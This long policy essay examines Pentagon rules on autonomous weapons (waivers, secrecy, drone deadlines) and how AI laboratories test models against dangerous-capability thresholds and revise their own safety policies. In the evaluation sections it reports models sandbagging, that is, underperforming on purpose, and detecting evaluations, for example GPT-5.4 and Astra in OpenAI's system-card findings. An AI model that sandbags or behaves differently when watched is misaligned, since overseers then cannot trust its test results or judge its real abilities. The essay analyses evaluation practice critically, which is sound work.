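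Of these routes, only operator selection preserves the munition's original purpose, but it depends on a radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that link as the critical weakness of today's drones, because electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut it. A commander whose links had failed would have a strong reason to want the munition to select targets without an operator. The directive requires specific approval for that, which in a war might mean asking for a waiver.

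### What a waiver removes

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Only the four officials who carry out the reviews can request a waiver, so the request comes from someone whose approval the weapon would otherwise need. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on the waiver.

Human Rights Watch was right to call this a significant loophole, although it is a limited one. The waiver covers the approvals and the list of points that senior officials must verify, but the directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgement still apply. However, no senior official would have to check that the service had followed those rules, and this check is most needed when a service is in a hurry.

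Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

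No such notice appears to have become public, but that is only weak evidence that there have been no waivers, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish the notices. The law also gives the committees no power to block a waiver, and they may learn of one a month after troops have started using the weapon. However, the duty to notify also covers any directive that replaces the current one, so the Pentagon can't escape it by issuing a new directive.

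A more serious gap is that the law covers only waivers. If officials decide that a weapon is semi-autonomous or purely defensive, it needs no waiver, so Section 1061 requires no notice. A doubtful classification could therefore let a weapon skip the review without the notice that a waiver requires.

Two other laws partly fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons, and must send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Section 1061 now requires that report to cover legal reviews too. The committees should therefore know a good deal more than the public.

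### What officials have disclosed since 2019

In 2019 officials said that no weapon had needed the review, but by 2023 they no longer answered so plainly. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes several months of questions about whether any weapon had been reviewed or approved under the revised rules. A spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". When asked again, the spokesperson had nothing to add about systems that had gone through the review or were in it.

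Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, also declined to discuss particular weapons. He said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems and described the working group as a clearing house for people unsure whether their designs needed review.

The most informative remark came from an unnamed senior defence official, who told DefenseScoop at a conference in August 2023, "We have started that process." The official added that the details were "not unclassified" and that the department was applying the rigour of the new rules. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review or that someone was preparing a submission, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers had approved or refused anything.

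Little has become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

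### Explaining an empty record

Secrecy best explains the silence since 2023, given what the official said at the conference. It doesn't explain why a spokesperson gave a total of zero in 2019 instead of declining to comment.

Exemptions probably explain much of that zero. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, cited Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx guns that defend ships and ground bases as evidence of the American military's long experience with autonomy. These are supervised defences against fast attacks, a kind of weapon the directive exempts. They are older than the directive, so their designers were not avoiding the review. The Pentagon probably shaped the exemptions in 2012 around weapons already in service.

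It is also possible that few services had a design ready for formal development before 2019, which would have left reviewers with little to examine. The Congressional Research Service says that lethal autonomous weapons are "not yet in widespread development", and CSIS says that no country has fielded a drone that can plan, navigate, find a target and strike entirely on its own.

On the most favourable reading, the review deterred services from proposing dangerous weapons. However, no official has publicly named a project that a service dropped or redesigned because of it, and one well-documented case would considerably strengthen the Pentagon's argument. The working group gives programmes a way to change course early. An office that learns its design needs the review could change it to require the operator to choose the target, and the weapon would then need no senior approval.

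Such a change would count both as deterrence and as designing to fit an exemption. Whether it made anyone safer would depend on what the operator actually did. An operator who studies the image and sometimes rejects the target is a real safeguard, but if the operator has two seconds and approves everything, the change mostly just reduces the programme's paperwork.

The Pentagon could settle much of this without describing any weapon, by publishing yearly totals of weapons submitted, approved, refused and waived. The public could then see whether the review had ever stopped a weapon. Even a total might sometimes help an adversary, particularly if only one weapon was counted. But the spokesperson who declined to answer in 2023 gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason.

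### Deadlines for drones

The Pentagon has been far more open about its schedules. In 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones across several domains of warfare within two years. She said Replicator drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme might hasten the decision on whether to let machines kill without a person's approval.

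Replicator also exposed a weakness in how the directive assigns powers. Hicks, who had signed the revised directive as Deputy Secretary in January 2023, was the only official who could waive the senior review. A few months later she was also responsible for the Pentagon's most prominent drone deadline. The official who judges whether a military need is urgent shouldn't be the one who promised the delivery date, though nothing public suggests that Hicks granted a waiver to meet the deadline.

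In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to buy drones faster, aiming to equip every Army squad with small expendable ones by the end of fiscal year 2026. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator late in 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. Many of the drones this money buys will need no senior review, because a soldier will steer them or choose their targets. But services buying on this scale will probably want more autonomy before long, because a strike by one small drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people, according to CSIS.

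In January 2026 Hegseth called for an "AI-first" military in a memorandum quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Two memorandums later that year, on defence against drones, pressed the officials who grant approvals to act faster. The first, dated 28 September, told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). That memorandum was partly aimed at slow safety reviews. A corrected version, dated 5 November, told officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

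Hegseth had reason to hurry because unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Many counter-drone weapons would qualify for the exemption for supervised base defence, so the memorandums may never have affected a senior review. However, they discourage officials from refusing requests, because an official who refuses must now report having created a risk, even if the system was unsafe.

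The corrected version also dropped a line assigning a deputy general counsel to help coordinate a "fielding review". This looks like an administrative fix rather than the removal of a safety check, because Hegseth removed every mention of that lawyer's post, and completed legal reviews still go to the department's general counsel.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, confer with Congress about new powers by the end of that month, and nominate a commander by 7 January. They wrote that if Congress doesn't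 pass the legislation, Hegseth can "delegate available authorities as necessary".

None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns weapons testing or the senior review. That isn't necessarily a problem, since a headquarters can open on time without fielding any autonomous weapons. The danger will come when the command has its own delivery targets and the reviewers are still waiting for test results. Public records don't show a case of this, so the claim that schedule has overridden the review remains unproven.

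### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon's previous revision of the directive, in January 2023, lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and the new working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits, and Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". He justified the revision by saying that people inside and outside the Pentagon had misunderstood the rules. That is a reasonable defence, because an officer who wrongly believes that autonomous weapons are banned may abandon a useful design, and one who has never heard of the review may skip it.

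The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as well as rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't specify whether the senior review counts as one of those barriers or as a safeguard.

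No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so on the public evidence the January 2023 rules still stand. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. Hegseth would have had to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days, but no one else. The president also ordered a classified annex to his memorandum by the same September date, so part of the new policy could be secret.

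The department's description of those rules has changed. In a statement quoted by NOTUS, it says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and the Congressional Research Service uses "human out of the loop" for the weapons the senior review is meant to examine. If the department meant only that a person always switches the weapon on, its statement is consistent with the directive but does not establish who chooses the target.

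Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order to warn against a hurried rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He was concerned about friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an adversary who learned to fool a hastily fielded weapon could deliberately cause an accident in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied that risk and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. His argument should matter to people who care mainly about military strength, because careful testing would help American forces keep access to the bases and airspace they need to fight.

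Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concluded in March that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, after the department rejected Anthropic's refusal to let its models serve in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is indirect evidence, because it was over whether a supplier could set limits, and the Pentagon could refuse a company's limits while still enforcing its own. A policy the department adopted in January also supports the prediction. It required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which took it as a sign that officials would reconsider earlier restraints.

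CSIS supports the rewrite and wants the military to adopt autonomy faster, but its main proposal would bring more systems under the directive. CSIS argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. A missile that hits whatever it is told to hit may look semi-autonomous, even if a program chose the target instead of the operator. CSIS would count that program as an autonomous weapon, which would close a way around the review that the Pentagon had little reason to worry about when it issued the directive in 2012.

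CSIS's case for speed is less convincing. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. But earlier in the same paper, CSIS says that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and that Russia has merely come closest. Its practical advice is sound: experiment now in American training exercises. This requires no change to the review, since testing and exercises don't count as fielding.

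The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so that a future secretary could not delete it. The bill would also require every covered weapon to allow human supervision and intervention, which the directive's general definition of an autonomous weapon does not require, and to keep records of how it selected targets. It would create a repository of failures and near misses. The committee doesn't propose a ban on these weapons, which the United States also doesn't support in the UN talks, and its bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

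The committee would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against an adapting enemy. The director's office judges weapons independently of the services that buy them. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

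## How laboratories test whether a model has reached a threshold

AI laboratories usually test their own models and have no equivalent of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Testers also can't safely observe whether a model would help novices make a biological weapon, so they measure performance on easier tasks and infer the answer from that.

### From a threat model to a decision

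OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. For biology, it divides the work of making a weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Specialists then write test questions about the difficult steps in each stage, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

Most of these tests are automated, and OpenAI runs them before it deploys any model the framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that would suggest the model may have reached the dangerous capability. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, assessments by outside evaluators, or laboratory studies.

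Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do. The version customers use may refuse a question it could answer, so OpenAI tests one that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software for using tools and completing long tasks. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may find better methods after release.

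The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. It relies on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

If every automated score is below its indicative threshold, the group may end its inquiry. The most dangerous error is therefore a score that is too low, since a high score leads to more work.

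### What a low score can rule out

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 models, ten of which could help a novice make a weapon. Its test gives a high score to eight of the dangerous models and to 27 of the 90 harmless ones. The other 65 score low, and two of them are dangerous. A low score therefore reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3%. This is useful, but a laboratory that released all 65 would release two dangerous models.

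Now suppose models have improved and 50 of the next 100 are dangerous. The test is as good as before and still misses one dangerous model in five, but 22% of the models that score low are now dangerous.

| 100 models tested | Dangerous models among low scorers | Dangerous models among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 10 dangerous models | 2 of 65 (3%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Original test, 50 dangerous models | 10 of 45 (22%) | 40 of 55 (73%) |
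| Easy test, 10 dangerous models | 0 of 9 (0%) | 10 of 91 (11%) |

A rule-out therefore becomes weaker as models approach the threshold, which is when a laboratory most needs it.

The last row describes a test so easy that all ten dangerous models do well, along with 81 of the 90 harmless ones. A high score raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, so it is very weak evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. A low score on such an easy test would be very reassuring, but capable models rarely get one.

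No laboratory can calculate these rates for its own tests, because nobody has a collection of models proved to be dangerous. A robotaxi company can check its predictions against crashes after launch, but the equivalent data on biological weapons would come from attacks that laboratories hope never happen.

### Why a model may score too low

Testers sometimes don't try hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

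Refusals can change whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a multiple-choice test on the practical knowledge that people usually acquire by working in a laboratory. The model scored 65%, below the 80% cut-off. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83.8%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI was right to publish both.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so a model with a one-in-ten chance on each try would pass 81% of the time. Allowing 16 tries better represents an attacker who can keep trying than allowing only one.

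A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.4 did this only when it had an explicit goal that a low score would serve, and that its accuracy then fell by six percentage points in one test. Apollo also found that the model showed awareness of being evaluated 21.3% of the time, more than earlier models. Bengio and colleagues warn that such awareness could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. By September, OpenAI had found that its Astra model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to do so. These findings make low scores less reassuring, though they don't prove that a model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real threshold test.

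### Biology, where precaution came first

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of misuse filters and stronger protections for the model's weights. For earlier models, Anthropic had ruled out with confidence that they had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under the lower standard.

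Anthropic had described its planned safeguards seven months earlier. They included classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers), slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Anthropic later wrote that complying with its policy had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that it had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. This is good evidence that the gate changed the company's behaviour before anyone had proved the danger.

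OpenAI first gave a High rating in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI too acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could give a novice enough help to cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its thresholds, to leave time to prepare safeguards. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for cybersecurity, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not conclude that either model had reached the threshold itself. An alert reduces the need to prove that a model is dangerous before preparing safeguards, but it helps only if the safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold.

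By July 2026, OpenAI's biology tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had reached the High threshold. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports four tests for that threshold, run on a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that have gone wrong | 350 | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
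| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

All but one of the cut-offs are set at the 80th percentile of the human experts tested. The exception, a score of 80%, is what the experts get as a group when the most common answer to each question counts as theirs. Terra scored 4.1 points higher, but chance could move a score on a 60-question test by about nine points in either direction.

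OpenAI treated all three models as High, although they had failed one test and it thought two of the others might be saturated, meaning that models already score too well for the tests to show much further improvement. It said laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. This was a sensible way to handle ambiguous results, but OpenAI hadn't tied the rating to a fixed number of passes, so a less cautious company could have cited the same failed test as a reason to rate the models below High.

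Between March and July, OpenAI also changed its standard of comparison from the average virologist, who scored 22.1% on the virology test, to the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 easily cleared both, so the change didn't affect its rating, but it shows how freely a company can move a cut-off when it scores its own tests.

Three further tests concerned the Critical threshold. In one, Sol predicted how well altered viral shells would package their contents. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the real results, below the cut-off of 0.600 and almost the same as the previous model's 0.528. In another, models had to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the cut-off at 30% after consulting experts. Sol missed the cut-offs in all three tests, and OpenAI concluded that none of the models needed a Critical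 rating. The conclusion is reasonable, but OpenAI called the 0.600 cut-off preliminary, and a low score rules out only the skill the test measures.

OpenAI has since tried less familiar tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment supported a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In another test, an outside group measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model could complete alone. Both tests are closer to real research than questions about broken protocols are, but OpenAI describes them as exploratory.

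### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But as the easy test in the example shows, passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

A wet-lab trial should be more informative, because it can test whether people with access to a model do better at real laboratory work than people without it. Anthropic supported an extensive trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

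OpenAI's releases show how quickly a trial can go out of date. It published the GPT-5.4 card in March 2026, the GPT-5.6 card in July, the Astra card in early September and the GPT-6.2 card in November. A six-month trial of GPT-5.4 that began on its release would have finished just as Astra came out. A slow trial can still support a warning about current models, since a finding that GPT-5.4 gave novices dangerous help would probably have applied to Astra too. But it can't show that current models are safe, because Astra might have been dangerous even if GPT-5.4 was not.

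Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act. It now says that its uncertainty about whether a model has reached one makes a weak case to outsiders. A company can add filters because its model might be dangerous, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor to do the same.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did the same with GPT-5.4 in March and explained its reasoning in more detail. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill. If a model failed any of the tests, OpenAI could rule out a High rating,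 because the model lacked a skill that all those attacks had needed. Passing all three meant only that the model might be High.

GPT-5.4 passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High, though it said it could not be certain the model had the capability. The tests were easier than real attacks in several ways. The web applications in one test had flaws that OpenAI's experts considered relatively straightforward, and the simulated networks in another had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones.

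On those networks, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% and GPT-5.4 passed 73%. In one scenario involving a leaked credential, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded but both newer models failed all 16 attempts. This may only be luck, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each try would fail 16 times in a row about 19% of the time. Failing a scenario therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill.

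Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that GPT-5.4 was much better at isolated tasks than at long operations. The model succeeded in 88% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 48% of attempts at evading defences. In a separate set of 11 long scenarios, its average success rate was 11%. It solved five of them at least once, while GPT-5.2 solved one.

OpenAI's method is a careful way of ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, but it assumes that future attacks will need the same skills as past ones, which were carried out by people. A model that can make thousands of attempts at little cost might do serious damage even if it doesn't succeed consistently.

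In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Less than eight weeks later, it rated another model, Astra, Critical, so the July finding was no longer a good guide to what the company was building.

### Judging whether a model can do AI research

A laboratory can safely test its own model on AI research by watching it work, but it has to judge how much of a researcher's job the model could take over.

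On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

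So Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, which makes the disputed finding less worrying. But it had resolved its doubt the opposite way in 2025, when it couldn't rule out the danger in biology and so activated the safeguards the threshold required. With Opus 4.6 it relied on a judgement it admitted was subjective, found that the threshold hadn't been crossed and added a precaution of its own choosing.

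OpenAI was more confident in March, when it found that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for self-improvement. One of its tests used 20 real problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 8.33%. OpenAI also tested whether models could change its private code and whether they could win medals in machine-learning competitions.

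Eight months later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and biology and Critical in cybersecurity. According to the card, Astra was the company's first externally released model to reach High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a companion model, received the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity but fell below High in self-improvement.

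Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with admitting the High rating "rather than dodging", but was more worried about the tests behind the other ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated, and its scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly. He raised the possibility that the model was sandbagging. He thought it was probably not Critical in biology, but was not confident of this. The small fall in scores is weak evidence of sandbagging, since OpenAI had seen similar falls in July and attributed them to noise and saturation.

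### Two and a half years of progress before the gate closes

The next threshold in self-improvement, Critical, would at least pause development. Its lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", a period that OpenAI does not define. If it means six months, the calculation is simple:

5 × 0.5 years = 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace

Half a year of progress would have happened at the old pace anyway, so the indicator allows two extra years of progress before the gate closes. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the accelerated time is four weeks. At that rate, six months would contain six and a half generations, so the first model to cause the acceleration would be several generations old before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been met.

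Reading the period as shorter reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because three months at the same speed would still be 15 months of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, estimates about three years of progress, which at that speed means waiting a little over seven months.

OpenAI doesn't have to wait for this indicator. It can act on the earlier one, a superhuman research agent, and its framework calls for extreme caution with any model the company forecasts will reach Critical. But if its leaders disagree about whether an agent is superhuman, only the later indicator offers a numerical test, and the result depends on what they count as a generation.

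Anthropic's threshold is lower. The company clarified in its policy in April 2026 that the threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. Six months at that rate would bring one year of progress, compared with two and a half years at five times the normal rate. The two companies use different baselines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a threshold of twice the normal rate should usually be reached before one of five times.

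The essay proposes a halt when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take human experts two months. The nonprofit evaluator METR would measure this, and an independent body would judge the result. This threshold would be easier to check than one that requires months of acceleration first. It would be expensive, though, because somebody would have to create enough two-month tasks and time people doing them. Testers could extrapolate from shorter tasks, but the halt would then depend on an estimate that the developer could dispute.

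### Precaution at the developer's discretion

Precautionary activation, in which a company adds safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, is the best answer the laboratories have found to weak tests. If a company had to prove the danger first, it could sell the model without safeguards for as long as the evidence was unclear. Acting earlier means that the company pays for some unnecessary filters, but the public avoids some of the risk. In 2025 and 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted safeguards that they could have argued against.

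OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work on GPT-5.6. Its new cyber safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would get in the way of some legitimate users, and it let those users retry their requests on less capable models. These measures were a substantial burden, but they still allowed OpenAI to release the product. A company's willingness to add filters when in doubt is therefore weak evidence that it would also stop development.

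Critics of self-assessment object that a company free to treat a model as dangerous when unsure about it is also free to treat it as safe. The objection is strongest for self-improvement because, according to the May 2026 essay, this was the only one of OpenAI's tracked areas in which no outside evaluator had tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing if the company decides a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

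Such tests can bind a developer to some extent. OpenAI's own staff found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold in self-improvement, and the company published the result, although it could have pointed to the vague definition and waited. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 also constrained a product it wanted to sell. But in each case the developer chose how to resolve the doubt, and no outsider could have compelled a different decision.

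Even without better science, a laboratory could narrow that discretion by publishing, before testing, which combination of results will count as reaching the threshold. It could also let an outside evaluator decide whether mixed results meet the threshold. To judge AI research ability, the evaluator would need unusual access, because OpenAI's most realistic tests use its private code and the records of its own failed experiments.

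## How laboratories rewrote their own rules as models approached the thresholds

AI laboratories interpret their own test results and can also rewrite the rules that determine what those results require. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. It publishes a changelog, so outsiders can compare each revision with the models that were close to release at the time. The table leaves out two smaller revisions from April 2026.

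| Version | Main change | Model closest to release |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Less frequent testing, with no tests named in advance | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | No duty to protect weights from certain insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
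| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation | Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks later |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of help with novel biological weapons | Claude Fable 5, two weeks later |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Models already in use that month |

### The first promise and its first revision

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its rules to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. It also committed to run a full set of evaluations every three months and leave a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured the buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the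 efficiency of the algorithms.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted other lapses besides the weak prompting techniques described earlier. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, though the policy did not clearly allow this. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

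Version 2.0 relaxed the rules that Anthropic had struggled to follow. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. In the changelog to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the three-month interval had made its teams test often when they should have been improving their methods, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer a model needed. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

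These changes mostly corrected bad rules. A three-day delay harms nobody, and a company can't keep to a buffer it doesn't know how to measure. Requiring an affirmative case is also stricter in principle, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. But a company will seldom visibly fail if it assembles its argument afterwards instead of naming a test and a pass mark beforehand.

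Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also reduced the consequences of crossing one threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger only further tests and faster preparation, instead of the stronger safeguards required by the first version. Anthropic judged that this ability, at the level it had first described, did not call for those safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, so the policy did not become weaker in every respect.

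### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive neatly grouped into levels, and said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and by then the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic had done some of that work in the March revision, which added a higher threshold for weapons and split the one for AI research.

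The May revision is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced it was applying ASL-3 to Opus 4.

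Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the biological danger comes from many people using a model without its filters, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But a single employee who stole and published the weights would give everyone an unfiltered model, and Anthropic could not fix that with an update, as it can a jailbreak.

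Anthropic has not disclosed whether it would have met the earlier standard when it released Opus 4. If it would have met that standard, it had little reason to change it that week. This is the clearest case of a laboratory loosening a condition just before it applied to a model, although Anthropic recorded the change publicly and the rest of ASL-3 still required real work.

### What version 3.0 took away

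Anthropic decided, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
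| Theft of weights by states | Company must protect against it at a higher level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automating entry-level research | Company must show how it has dealt with misalignment | No threshold |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Higher of two research thresholds | Only research threshold |
| Public account of overall risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

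The missing research threshold looks most like a requirement that Anthropic dropped just as it was about to apply. Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage, so it avoided less work than the timing suggests. However, a company that concludes in a voluntary report that the risk is too high is still free to proceed.

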